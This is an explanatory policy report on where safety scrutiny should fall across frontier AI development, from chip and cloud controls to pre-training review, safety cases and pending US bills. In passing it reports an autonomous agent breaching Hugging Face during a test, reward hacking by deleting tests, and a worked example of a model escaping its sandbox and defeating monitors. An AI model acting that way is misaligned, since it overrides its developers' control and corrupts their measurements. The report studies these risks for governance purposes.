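# Which stages of frontier AI development should face safety scrutiny

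## The stages of frontier AI development and the forms scrutiny takes

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Producing one involves many stages, beginning with chips and data centres and ending with use by customers. Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about which stages safety reviewers should examine and which steps a company should need permission to take.

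In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By December members of the US Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who tests models and when.

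### One model, from chips to customers

The table shows nine stages in the development of Heron, a model built by an invented company. The times are rough guesses for this one case, and several stages overlap.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who does the work | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing supply | Chips, energy, capital | A working cluster | Chip makers, data-centre builders, cloud firms | One to three years |
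| Software tools | Algorithms, open-source and in-house code | Training code, sandboxes, monitoring | Infrastructure engineers | Continuous |
| Data collection and filtering | Web text, vendor data, synthetic data | A cleaned dataset | Data teams, outside suppliers | Several months |
| Pre-training | Dataset, cluster, code | A base model | Pre-training researchers | One to three months |
| Post-training | Base model, tasks, graders | A model that follows instructions and completes tasks | Reinforcement learning and alignment teams | Weeks to months |
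| Evaluation | Saved versions of the model, test suites | Evidence about abilities and behaviour | In-house testers, sometimes outsiders | Days to weeks, repeated |
| Internal deployment | A finished or nearly finished model | Code, research, data for the next model | Employees across the company | Weeks to months before release, then ongoing |
| Release | The model, safeguards, a decision to launch | A paid service or a downloadable file | Product, security and legal teams | Weeks of preparation |
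| Use | Customers' requests | Answers, and actions in other systems | Customers and businesses | Months to years |

Some of Heron's data comes from people and some from other models. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide, lists outside vendors, open sources and synthetic data as origins of training data. Synthetic data is training data that a model produced. If the company adds ten million worked maths solutions written by Heron's predecessor to the dataset, those solutions are synthetic. In distillation, a closely related practice, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student picks up much of the teacher's ability at lower cost.

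In pre-training, Heron learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across the whole dataset. The news site UA.News, in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), calls this the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a large language model. People measure the size of a pre-training run in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format the chips use.

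A simple estimate gives the total for a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter (every adjustable number inside the model) takes part in processing every token. To make a prediction, each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters after the prediction costs about twice as much again, another 4. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

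If Heron has 200 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimated compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run takes about three million seconds, or roughly five weeks. The formula leaves out failed runs, experiments and everything that happens after pre-training. It also overstates the compute for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, unless one counts only the parameters in use.

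The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet good at following instructions. Engineers improve this in post-training. They first fine-tune Heron on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Each task takes place in an RL environment, a simulated setting where the model can act. For example, the environment might be a copy of a software project with a bug in it. Heron edits the code, and a grader, the program or model that scores attempts, runs the project's tests and returns a number.

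If a grader only checks that no test fails, a model can earn full marks by deleting the tests, and training will reinforce that behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI published guidelines on RL training in September 2026 that recommend tuning graders to penalise such exploits, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They cover only this stage, not deployment inside or outside the company.

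Developers evaluate a model repeatedly, although the table gives evaluation only one row. RAND's diagram of development has arrows in both directions between pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation, because engineers return to training after a bad test result. The company may therefore have dozens of saved versions of Heron, some more capable or worse behaved than the one it eventually sells.

Internal deployment means using a model for practical work inside the company that built it. Weeks before any customer sees a model, Heron's engineers might use it to write code for its successor's training run. RAND lists research support and automated decision-making among such uses. Release makes the model available to anyone outside the company, either through a service the company can later withdraw or as downloadable weights (the file of parameters), which it cannot recall.

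### Trigger, object and gate

Proposals for scrutiny often conflate three choices that a rule-maker has to make separately. The trigger is what brings a safety duty into force. The object of scrutiny is what reviewers examine once the duty applies. The gate is a step that may not go ahead until the developer meets a safety condition.

A law might cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, require an independent laboratory to test whether the finished model helps with biological weapons, and forbid the company to offer it to customers until it passes. Heron, trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall under this law. The trigger is compute, the object is the model and the gate is release. No inspector would visit the data centre, even though compute determines which models the law covers. The company could also use Heron internally for a year before anyone tested it.

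Compute is only one possible trigger for scrutiny. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, uses capability. If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI will not deploy it without sufficient safeguards. At the Critical level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, does rely on legal compute thresholds.

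Laws can also use financial thresholds to decide what they cover. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the framework behind it would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, also sets two conditions, which are more than $100 million in training computation at US cloud prices and at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year.

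A badly placed trigger can miss the case people have in mind. The Kill Switch Act covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The bill therefore apparently would not have covered it.

Laws can require safety checks at almost any stage of development. Of the three December bills, the MONITOR Act would require one at release, while the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out five principles for legislation that would start scrutiny earlier. According to Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for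 AI Slowdown* (2026), they include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successors.

Companies have also set their own checkpoints. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in RL training on models intended for deployment, and it was still holding back its largest planned RL run. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News adds that the company continued smaller-scale research. These measures are all voluntary, and each company decides when its own work may proceed.

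### How strong the scrutiny is

Rules also differ in how much they demand. The least demanding require only notice, meaning that a developer tells an authority or the public that something exists or has happened. California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Record-keeping rules demand a little more, because the developer must preserve evidence that someone can examine later. For example, OpenAI suggests in its September guidelines that transcripts of agents' actions be kept in storage that nobody can overwrite.

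In an audit, an outside party reviews the developer. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would subject developers to review by independent verification organisations, in addition to requirements for published information, risk plans and incident reports, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Anthropic's draft has a similar provision, under which an outside evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce.

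Conditions let the work continue within limits. The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to set bounds on how fast a company's models gain capability and to require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as, in effect, a power to ban fully automated AI research. A permission requirement bars work until the developer gets approval. They describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime of this kind.

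The strongest form of scrutiny is the power to stop work or a service already under way. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, and defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The order is only approximate, since a company might well find an ordinary licence condition more burdensome than the power to stop in Anthropic's draft. To use that power, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model could foreseeably, and soon, cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

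A rule's strength also does not depend on how early in the chain it applies, although advocates often link the two. In *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, the campaign group PauseAI ranks regulation from use, through deployment and training runs, to hardware and algorithms. It argues that the later regulators step in, the higher the risk, since rules on deployment still leave room for an accident or a leak during training. That argument concerns timing, and a rule that applies early can still be weak. A duty to report large chip sales applies very early but demands far less than an order to switch off a public service, which comes late.

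### Where existing documents put their attention

The broadest evidence on how governance documents treat the stages comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group. It works with AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and proposals that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, in a pilot the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. An update in April 2026 raised the total to more than 1,000 and added lifecycle stages to the classification.

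The stages come from the OECD (2022), which lists six: planning and design, data collection, model building, validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents mention risks most often at the last two stages and less often at data collection. It calls this a "post-hoc framing" of AI risk and recommends giving more attention to the data stage.

The pattern is plausible, but it supports only modest conclusions. Most of the documents are American, and many are proposals that never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the classifier tends to find coverage where a document merely uses governance language, and the group is still validating the method. Mentions may also be brief. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a related study of 684 US federal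 documents, found that most documents that mention a given risk spend no more than a few sentences on it.

The OECD scheme is also a loose fit for frontier development. Its designers considered it most relevant to specific AI applications, and it has no separate stage for chip supply, RL environments or internal deployment. Counting how often documents mention each stage also cannot establish which stages should get the most attention, because a focus on use would be appropriate if most harm arises there.

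### Five positions and four questions

Five answers compete over where scrutiny should fall:

- Scrutinise the supply of computing power, because frontier training needs large numbers of chips that come from few suppliers and that authorities can count.
- Scrutinise the training run before it goes ahead, because a dangerous model can be stolen, misused or lost control of as soon as it exists.
- Scrutinise data, reward signals and tools, because these shape what a model can do and how it behaves.
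- Scrutinise release and use, because the danger of a model depends on who has it and what they connect it to.
- Scrutinise the developer as a whole, because the stages overlap and change, while the company's people, procedures and incentives carry over from one model to the next.

Which stages should face scrutiny depends largely on four questions. The first is whether serious harm can occur before release. If it cannot, gates on training and internal deployment cause delay for little benefit. The second is whether training compute still identifies the models that need scrutiny, as compute thresholds in law assume. The third is whether a regulator can separate making a model from making its inputs when earlier models write the training data and grade the new model's attempts. The fourth is what an outsider can check at each stage, and how much money, delay and exposure of secrets the checks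 would involve.

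## The case for scrutinising the supply of computing power

If the few firms that make AI chips or rent them out by the thousand share their records with a regulator, the regulator can learn before training begins who is able to train a frontier model.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out this argument at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, starting from the claim that compute (the field's word for computing power) drives capability. The amount used to train notable AI systems has doubled roughly every six months since 2010, and developers kept paying for more because larger runs reliably produced better models. They then name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that developers also need.

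### Four properties of computing power

Compute is detectable because frontier training takes place in data centres that can cover several football fields and need permits, cooling and a large power supply. Twenty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, the number in the Heron example, draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. A dataset sits on ordinary disks and an algorithm may fill only a few pages, so neither shows up on a satellite image.

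Computing power is also excludable, meaning whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. A data-centre owner can cut off a customer, and a chip running one customer's work cannot run another's at the same time. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold once someone has published them, because copies cost almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

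Compute is easy to measure because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their published speed. Nobody has a comparable measure of talent. Citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers. Civil liberties also limit how closely a state may track people or direct their work.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. Training data has no such bottleneck because it comes from many sources.

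Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the finished model, as follows:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the market shares behind them date from 2023 or earlier. The bottom row matters most for the choice of stage, because anyone with a copy of a finished model can run it on far less hardware than its training took. If rules apply only at deployment, regulators have to find small, scattered uses, some by criminals or hostile states, whereas if rules apply to supply, they deal with a few large buyers.

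### Following the chips

The simplest instrument is a register of chip sales. Makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and each chip would carry an identifier that is hard to forge. A seller can report who bought the chips, how many, and where it sent them, but it cannot see what the buyer does with them or whether the buyer sells them on. Export controls go further by requiring the seller to get a government licence before certain shipments.

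Sales records are unreliable when a buyer lies. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* gives an estimate of 140,000 high-performance GPUs smuggled into China in 2024, enough for seven clusters the size of Heron's. It adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, had one officer for all of South-East Asia.

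The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips, and exporters would have to tell BIS about any chip found outside its authorised destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In one method of checking location, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the signal being sent puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The Atlantic Council article supports the bill but acknowledges that location alone cannot show what a chip is used for.

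A register of large data centres tracks the buildings instead. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, told companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters, defined as those with fast networking between machines and a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Under this requirement, operators would disclose their capacity but not how they were using it.

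If each of Heron's 20,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, the cluster can perform 2 × 10¹⁹, a fifth of the reporting threshold. It could still train Heron in five weeks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the order would have missed some clusters capable of frontier training. A lower threshold would catch them, but it would also cover more data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

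### Cloud providers as the regulator's eyes

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which can continue to see how the chips are used after a chip seller no longer could. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose borrowing a method from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity.

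Under the scheme, the government sets a threshold as a total number of operations. Cloud firms bill by the chip-hour, so a provider can convert a customer's usage into operations without reading any code. As a customer approaches the threshold, the provider checks the company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider also asks what the computing is for and monitors for use that does not fit the answer. It keeps these records and reports to the government only customers who match a high-risk profile, such as a company with unclear funding or one that wants far more compute than today's leading models needed.

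The customer's stated purpose is the hardest part to check. Training a model and serving it to many users both take many chips, and some providers sell "confidential computing" services designed to keep the provider from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim also expect evasion. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers broke their deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. A developer could similarly split its computing across several accounts or cloud firms. Providers could share information to catch this, but US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other.

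Banking also shows that reporting rules can fail without enforcement. For more than a decade regulators did not enforce the banking rules, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

Heim and colleagues would have cloud providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers declare and cut off those who break the rules. Providers could probably use chip-hours, network traffic and power use to distinguish a large pre-training run from large-scale use of a finished model. For example, a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges traffic with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. Providers could also estimate how many operations a job used.

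Computing providers would keep most of their information about customers private unless a warrant or a suspected violation called for disclosure, although a regulator might require them to report large training runs in advance. Without access to a customer's code and data, they cannot tell which dataset a developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. They can easily close an account, but without that access they cannot yet identify and stop a single model.

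A provider is a weaker check when the developer owns it. Google and Meta own their data centres, and other leading developers have close partnerships with cloud firms. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its usage internal. That would close the legal gap, but the company would be keeping records on itself, so a regulator would need an independent way to check them.

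### Making unauthorised runs impractical

Under all these instruments, a determined developer can still start a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to remove that option. It argues that safety tests cannot find dangers nobody has thought of, so it is safer to limit computing power, which every very large run needs, before an uncontrollable model exists.

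Part of the limit would be built into the hardware. A cap on FLOP would stop chips from contributing more than a set amount of computation. Under offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence, so an authority could disable it by declining to renew. "Fixed set" designs would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a designated group of others, preventing a buyer from joining thousands of chips into a training cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine these measures with a worldwide chip register, customer checks, export controls and quotas on chip production. They compare the technical, tracking and legal parts to the legs of a tripod. The combination makes sense because, for instance, a smuggler who got a chip past the register would still need a licence to keep it running.

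*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to advanced chips as an incentive for countries to join an international agreement. Under this Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state could import the chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would start with chip identifiers and a register, then add random audits, and later add controls on the chips themselves. Belfield argues that the AI chip supply chain suits such a bargain better than the nuclear supply chain does. Each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

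Timing is the main weakness of both plans. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, yet they concede that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready. Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades. Chips already in data centres would also remain unrestricted unless their owners replaced or modified them. Controls could also erode the concentration of supply they rely on. Sastry and colleagues report concern that US restrictions have sped up China's efforts to build its own supply chain, although other observers reply that China was already doing so.

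### Chip and cloud rules in late 2026

The United States has the most developed controls on the supply of computing power, and tightened them in November 2026. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, but as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Data centres in South-East Asia grew to meet the demand.

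A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China, Macau and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed for Heron, 750 chips would take about two and a half years to complete its pre-training, so the rule applies well below frontier scale.

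The rule also applies to chips that have already left the seller. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it later begins to provide the restricted access. BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, that is a red flag the exporter must resolve. Operators that already serve the listed companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now also need licences, with exceptions.

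The legal footing is uncertain. According to another law firm's analysis, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity fell outside its export rules. The agency had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. It now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees called for the Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act and two other bills to be included in the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

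The November rule contains much of what Egan and Heim proposed, including a threshold, ownership checks and continuing duties for data centres, but its purpose is different. It applies when computing capacity is provided to companies from listed countries, whatever they plan to build. A US company could train even the most dangerous model in a US data centre without needing a licence under it. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. That ended a separate control on exporting advanced models' weights.

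Other governments collect some of the same information for other reasons. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use, as part of its environmental policy. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The EU AI Act uses training compute as a trigger for safety duties, but those duties fall on the model's developer.

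### Harmless work on the same chips

Chips that can train a frontier model can also run film recommendations or protein simulations, so strict controls could burden a lot of useful work. Licences might also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Sastry and colleagues add that a government database of who has how much compute would attract spies. They propose limiting these problems by applying the rules only to specialised data-centre chips, so most computer users would be unaffected. Egan and Heim would narrow the rules further, to the few customers whose usage reaches frontier scale.

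This reply works fairly well against the complaint about burden but less well against the complaint about aim. A regulator can use scale to choose which few customers to question, but a harmless large run and a dangerous one may look the same from outside. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from its November rule, which spares one known use but also gives customers a reason to misdescribe their work. Supply controls therefore need to be combined with scrutiny of the model itself.

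### Many small requests

Inference, the running of a finished model to produce answers or actions, uses the same hardware as training but can be spread across millions of small requests from many accounts. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that customer checks suit a few large clients who book long training runs, but work less well when programs generate the requests. Monitoring individual queries also invades privacy much more than recording the size of a training run does. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme.

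Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and judged that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use. That is encouraging for a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single rating.

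Defenders of supply controls can reply that large-scale inference still needs large data centres, and that cloud providers can see who uses them. This helps with a popular public service or a huge fleet of agents, but less inside an AI company, where heavy inference is normal. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was running inference during a test, and chip-hours alone would probably not have distinguished it from OpenAI's other work. Reinforcement learning also makes training and inference harder to tell apart in usage records, because the model's attempts at tasks are themselves inference.

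### Training spread over several sites

A developer might also divide a training run so that no single supplier sees all of it. Suppose customer checks begin at 10²⁵ FLOP and Heron's developer uses five cloud firms in turn, moving the partly trained model each week. Each firm would record about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track the rate of computation as well as the total. Each of the five firms would notice a customer using 20,000 chips at once, even for only a week.

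A run split across five sites, with 4,000 chips at each, would be harder to spot from the rate of computing at any one site. But the sites would have to exchange data throughout the run, and providers already meter traffic in and out of their clusters. The November rule covers such cases by adding up capacity across "linked data centres" that share work.

These replies require a small number of large sites whose operators are willing to share records, so the case for supply controls depends partly on how engineers will train future models. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that training across many sites, or on lower-quality chips, could make compute less detectable if it became practical. Belfield says that significant advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling.

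### Models that anyone can download

A person can download an open-weight model, one with published weights, and fine-tune it or connect it to tools with a modest number of chips and no large training run. Egan and Heim concede that some less advanced models, which don't need massive compute, already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and that their scheme would not catch them. This gap is widening because training a model to a given level of capability takes less hardware each year.

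Supporters can answer that somebody had to train the open model first. Controls on that original training run could hold back a dangerous model before its developer published the weights. They would have to apply in every country able to train such a model, so Belfield ties access to chips to treaty membership. Such controls come too late for models already in circulation. Sastry and colleagues suggest instead giving defenders a head start by directing the large clusters that governments can still oversee towards work such as cybersecurity and protection against biological threats.

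## The case for scrutinising the training run before it goes ahead

Before a training run, a developer has chips, code and a dataset, none of which can break into a computer or deceive an engineer. Afterwards, the developer has a model that may be able to do both and that a thief could copy. Requiring the developer to pass a safety review before the run would let reviewers intervene before such a model exists.

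Supporters of such a gate can also argue that it would impose little burden. Only a few companies train frontier models. They plan each run months ahead, because it takes up a large part of a cluster for weeks, and reviewing the plan costs little compared with carrying it out. Chip makers, toolmakers and data teams could carry on without seeking approval. A reviewer who reads the training plan will also know what is being trained, whereas a cloud provider that sees 20,000 busy chips may not know whether the customer is training Heron or a film recommender.

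The case for scrutinising a training run before it goes ahead assumes that there is one identifiable run to review, and that a reviewer can learn something useful about a model that does not exist yet.

### What a developer might have to do first

Some rules would require developers only to give notice of an upcoming training run. A stricter rule would make the developer assess the risks in writing before the run starts.

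Many company policies use conditions instead. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form: if a model has capability X, the company must delay deployment or development until protections Y are in place. For example, if Heron's latest version can find unknown flaws in widely used software, its developer might have to cut the training cluster off from the internet before continuing. People who disagree about how soon such a capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does.

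An if-then commitment lets training continue until a test finds something dangerous. A safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is acceptably safe before training proceeds. In safety-critical industries, safety cases traditionally concern whether a system is safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the method to development decisions, including training and fine-tuning. The argument then has to cover what the model might do on the developer's own cluster.

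Finally, someone may have to approve the run. It matters a great deal whether that person works for the developer or for a government. At almost all the training gates in use in 2026, the approver worked for the developer.

### Advance notice in the European Union

The EU AI Act imposes a notification duty that can apply before training starts. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for risks large enough to affect the EU market as a whole. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run begins.

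Heron's developer can calculate from the planned number of parameters and tokens that training would use 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two-week notification period would therefore start when the developer settles the plan, and the Commission could hear about Heron before training begins. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer, so it could start training the day after it notifies the Commission.

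The guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, so the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply during training too. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to schedule lighter evaluations along the way, at points they may define by time, training compute or stage of development.

In practice, a company can still concentrate its compliance work on later stages. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the EU and California laws, and the risk process in it covers models the company has deployed externally. It also covers some internally deployed models, but only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

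### How company conditions on training have changed

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the first company frameworks set conditions for halting development as well as release if the developer could not manage the risks. Developers typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

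OpenAI's conditions have changed since then. Its 2023 framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk. According to SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks*, the company could continue developing a model only if it scored high or below with protections in place, and could deploy it only if it scored medium or below. The framework also called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms as well as more computation.

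OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the four levels to two and replaced the ban on further development with a duty to have adequate safeguards during it. OpenAI can therefore keep training a model with Critical capabilities as long as it judges the safeguards good enough. The 2023 score already took protections into account, which limits the change. Under both versions, the rule depends mostly on tests of an existing model, so it is better at stopping a run than at preventing one from starting.

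Much of the language in company frameworks also leaves room for discretion. Many developers promise only that they "may consider" a pause, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Some judge their own risk relative to competitors. If several do this, each can relax its standards because another has and still comply with its own policy.

OpenAI tightened its practice after the Hugging Face breach. By November 2026, it was using safety cases and asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's judgements and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, but this wording doesn't specify which runs reach either body.

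The US government has offered voluntary advice on the same point. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that a developer start or resume a run only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies leave it to those leaders to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also advise checking that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

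### OpenAI's safety cases for reinforcement learning

The most detailed published plan for scrutinising training runs is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models' behaviour becomes complex in new ways at each new level of capability.

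A developer would have to document three kinds of protection: alignment, containment and monitoring. For Heron, the main claim might be that four more weeks of RL will not cause serious harm outside the cluster. The developer could support it with evidence that the model rarely tries to act outside its task, that the sandbox (the isolated environment where the model works) would block such attempts, and that monitors would alert staff if the sandbox failed.

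Suppose, using invented numbers, that tests suggest Heron tries to escape its sandbox in one task attempt in 100, that one in 100 of those escape attempts succeeds, and that monitors miss one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, the expected number of undetected escapes is one per million task attempts, or about 10 in a run of 10 million. But a model skilled enough to escape the sandbox might also be skilled enough to disable the logs. If every escape also defeats the monitors, the expected number rises to 1,000. A safety case therefore needs evidence about whether protections fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

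The guidelines' technical safeguards include automated and manual dataset reviews, grader tuning, alignment tests, stress tests, sandbox hardening, live monitoring and tamper-proof transcripts. The Indian Express also reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds at which such results block further work. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training on it could teach the model to hide its intentions.

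The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain how it happened. If Heron's safety case relied on the sandbox, a good dissent would describe the most likely way the sandbox could be breached. The dissent's value would depend a lot on whether its author's career would suffer if the run didn't go ahead.

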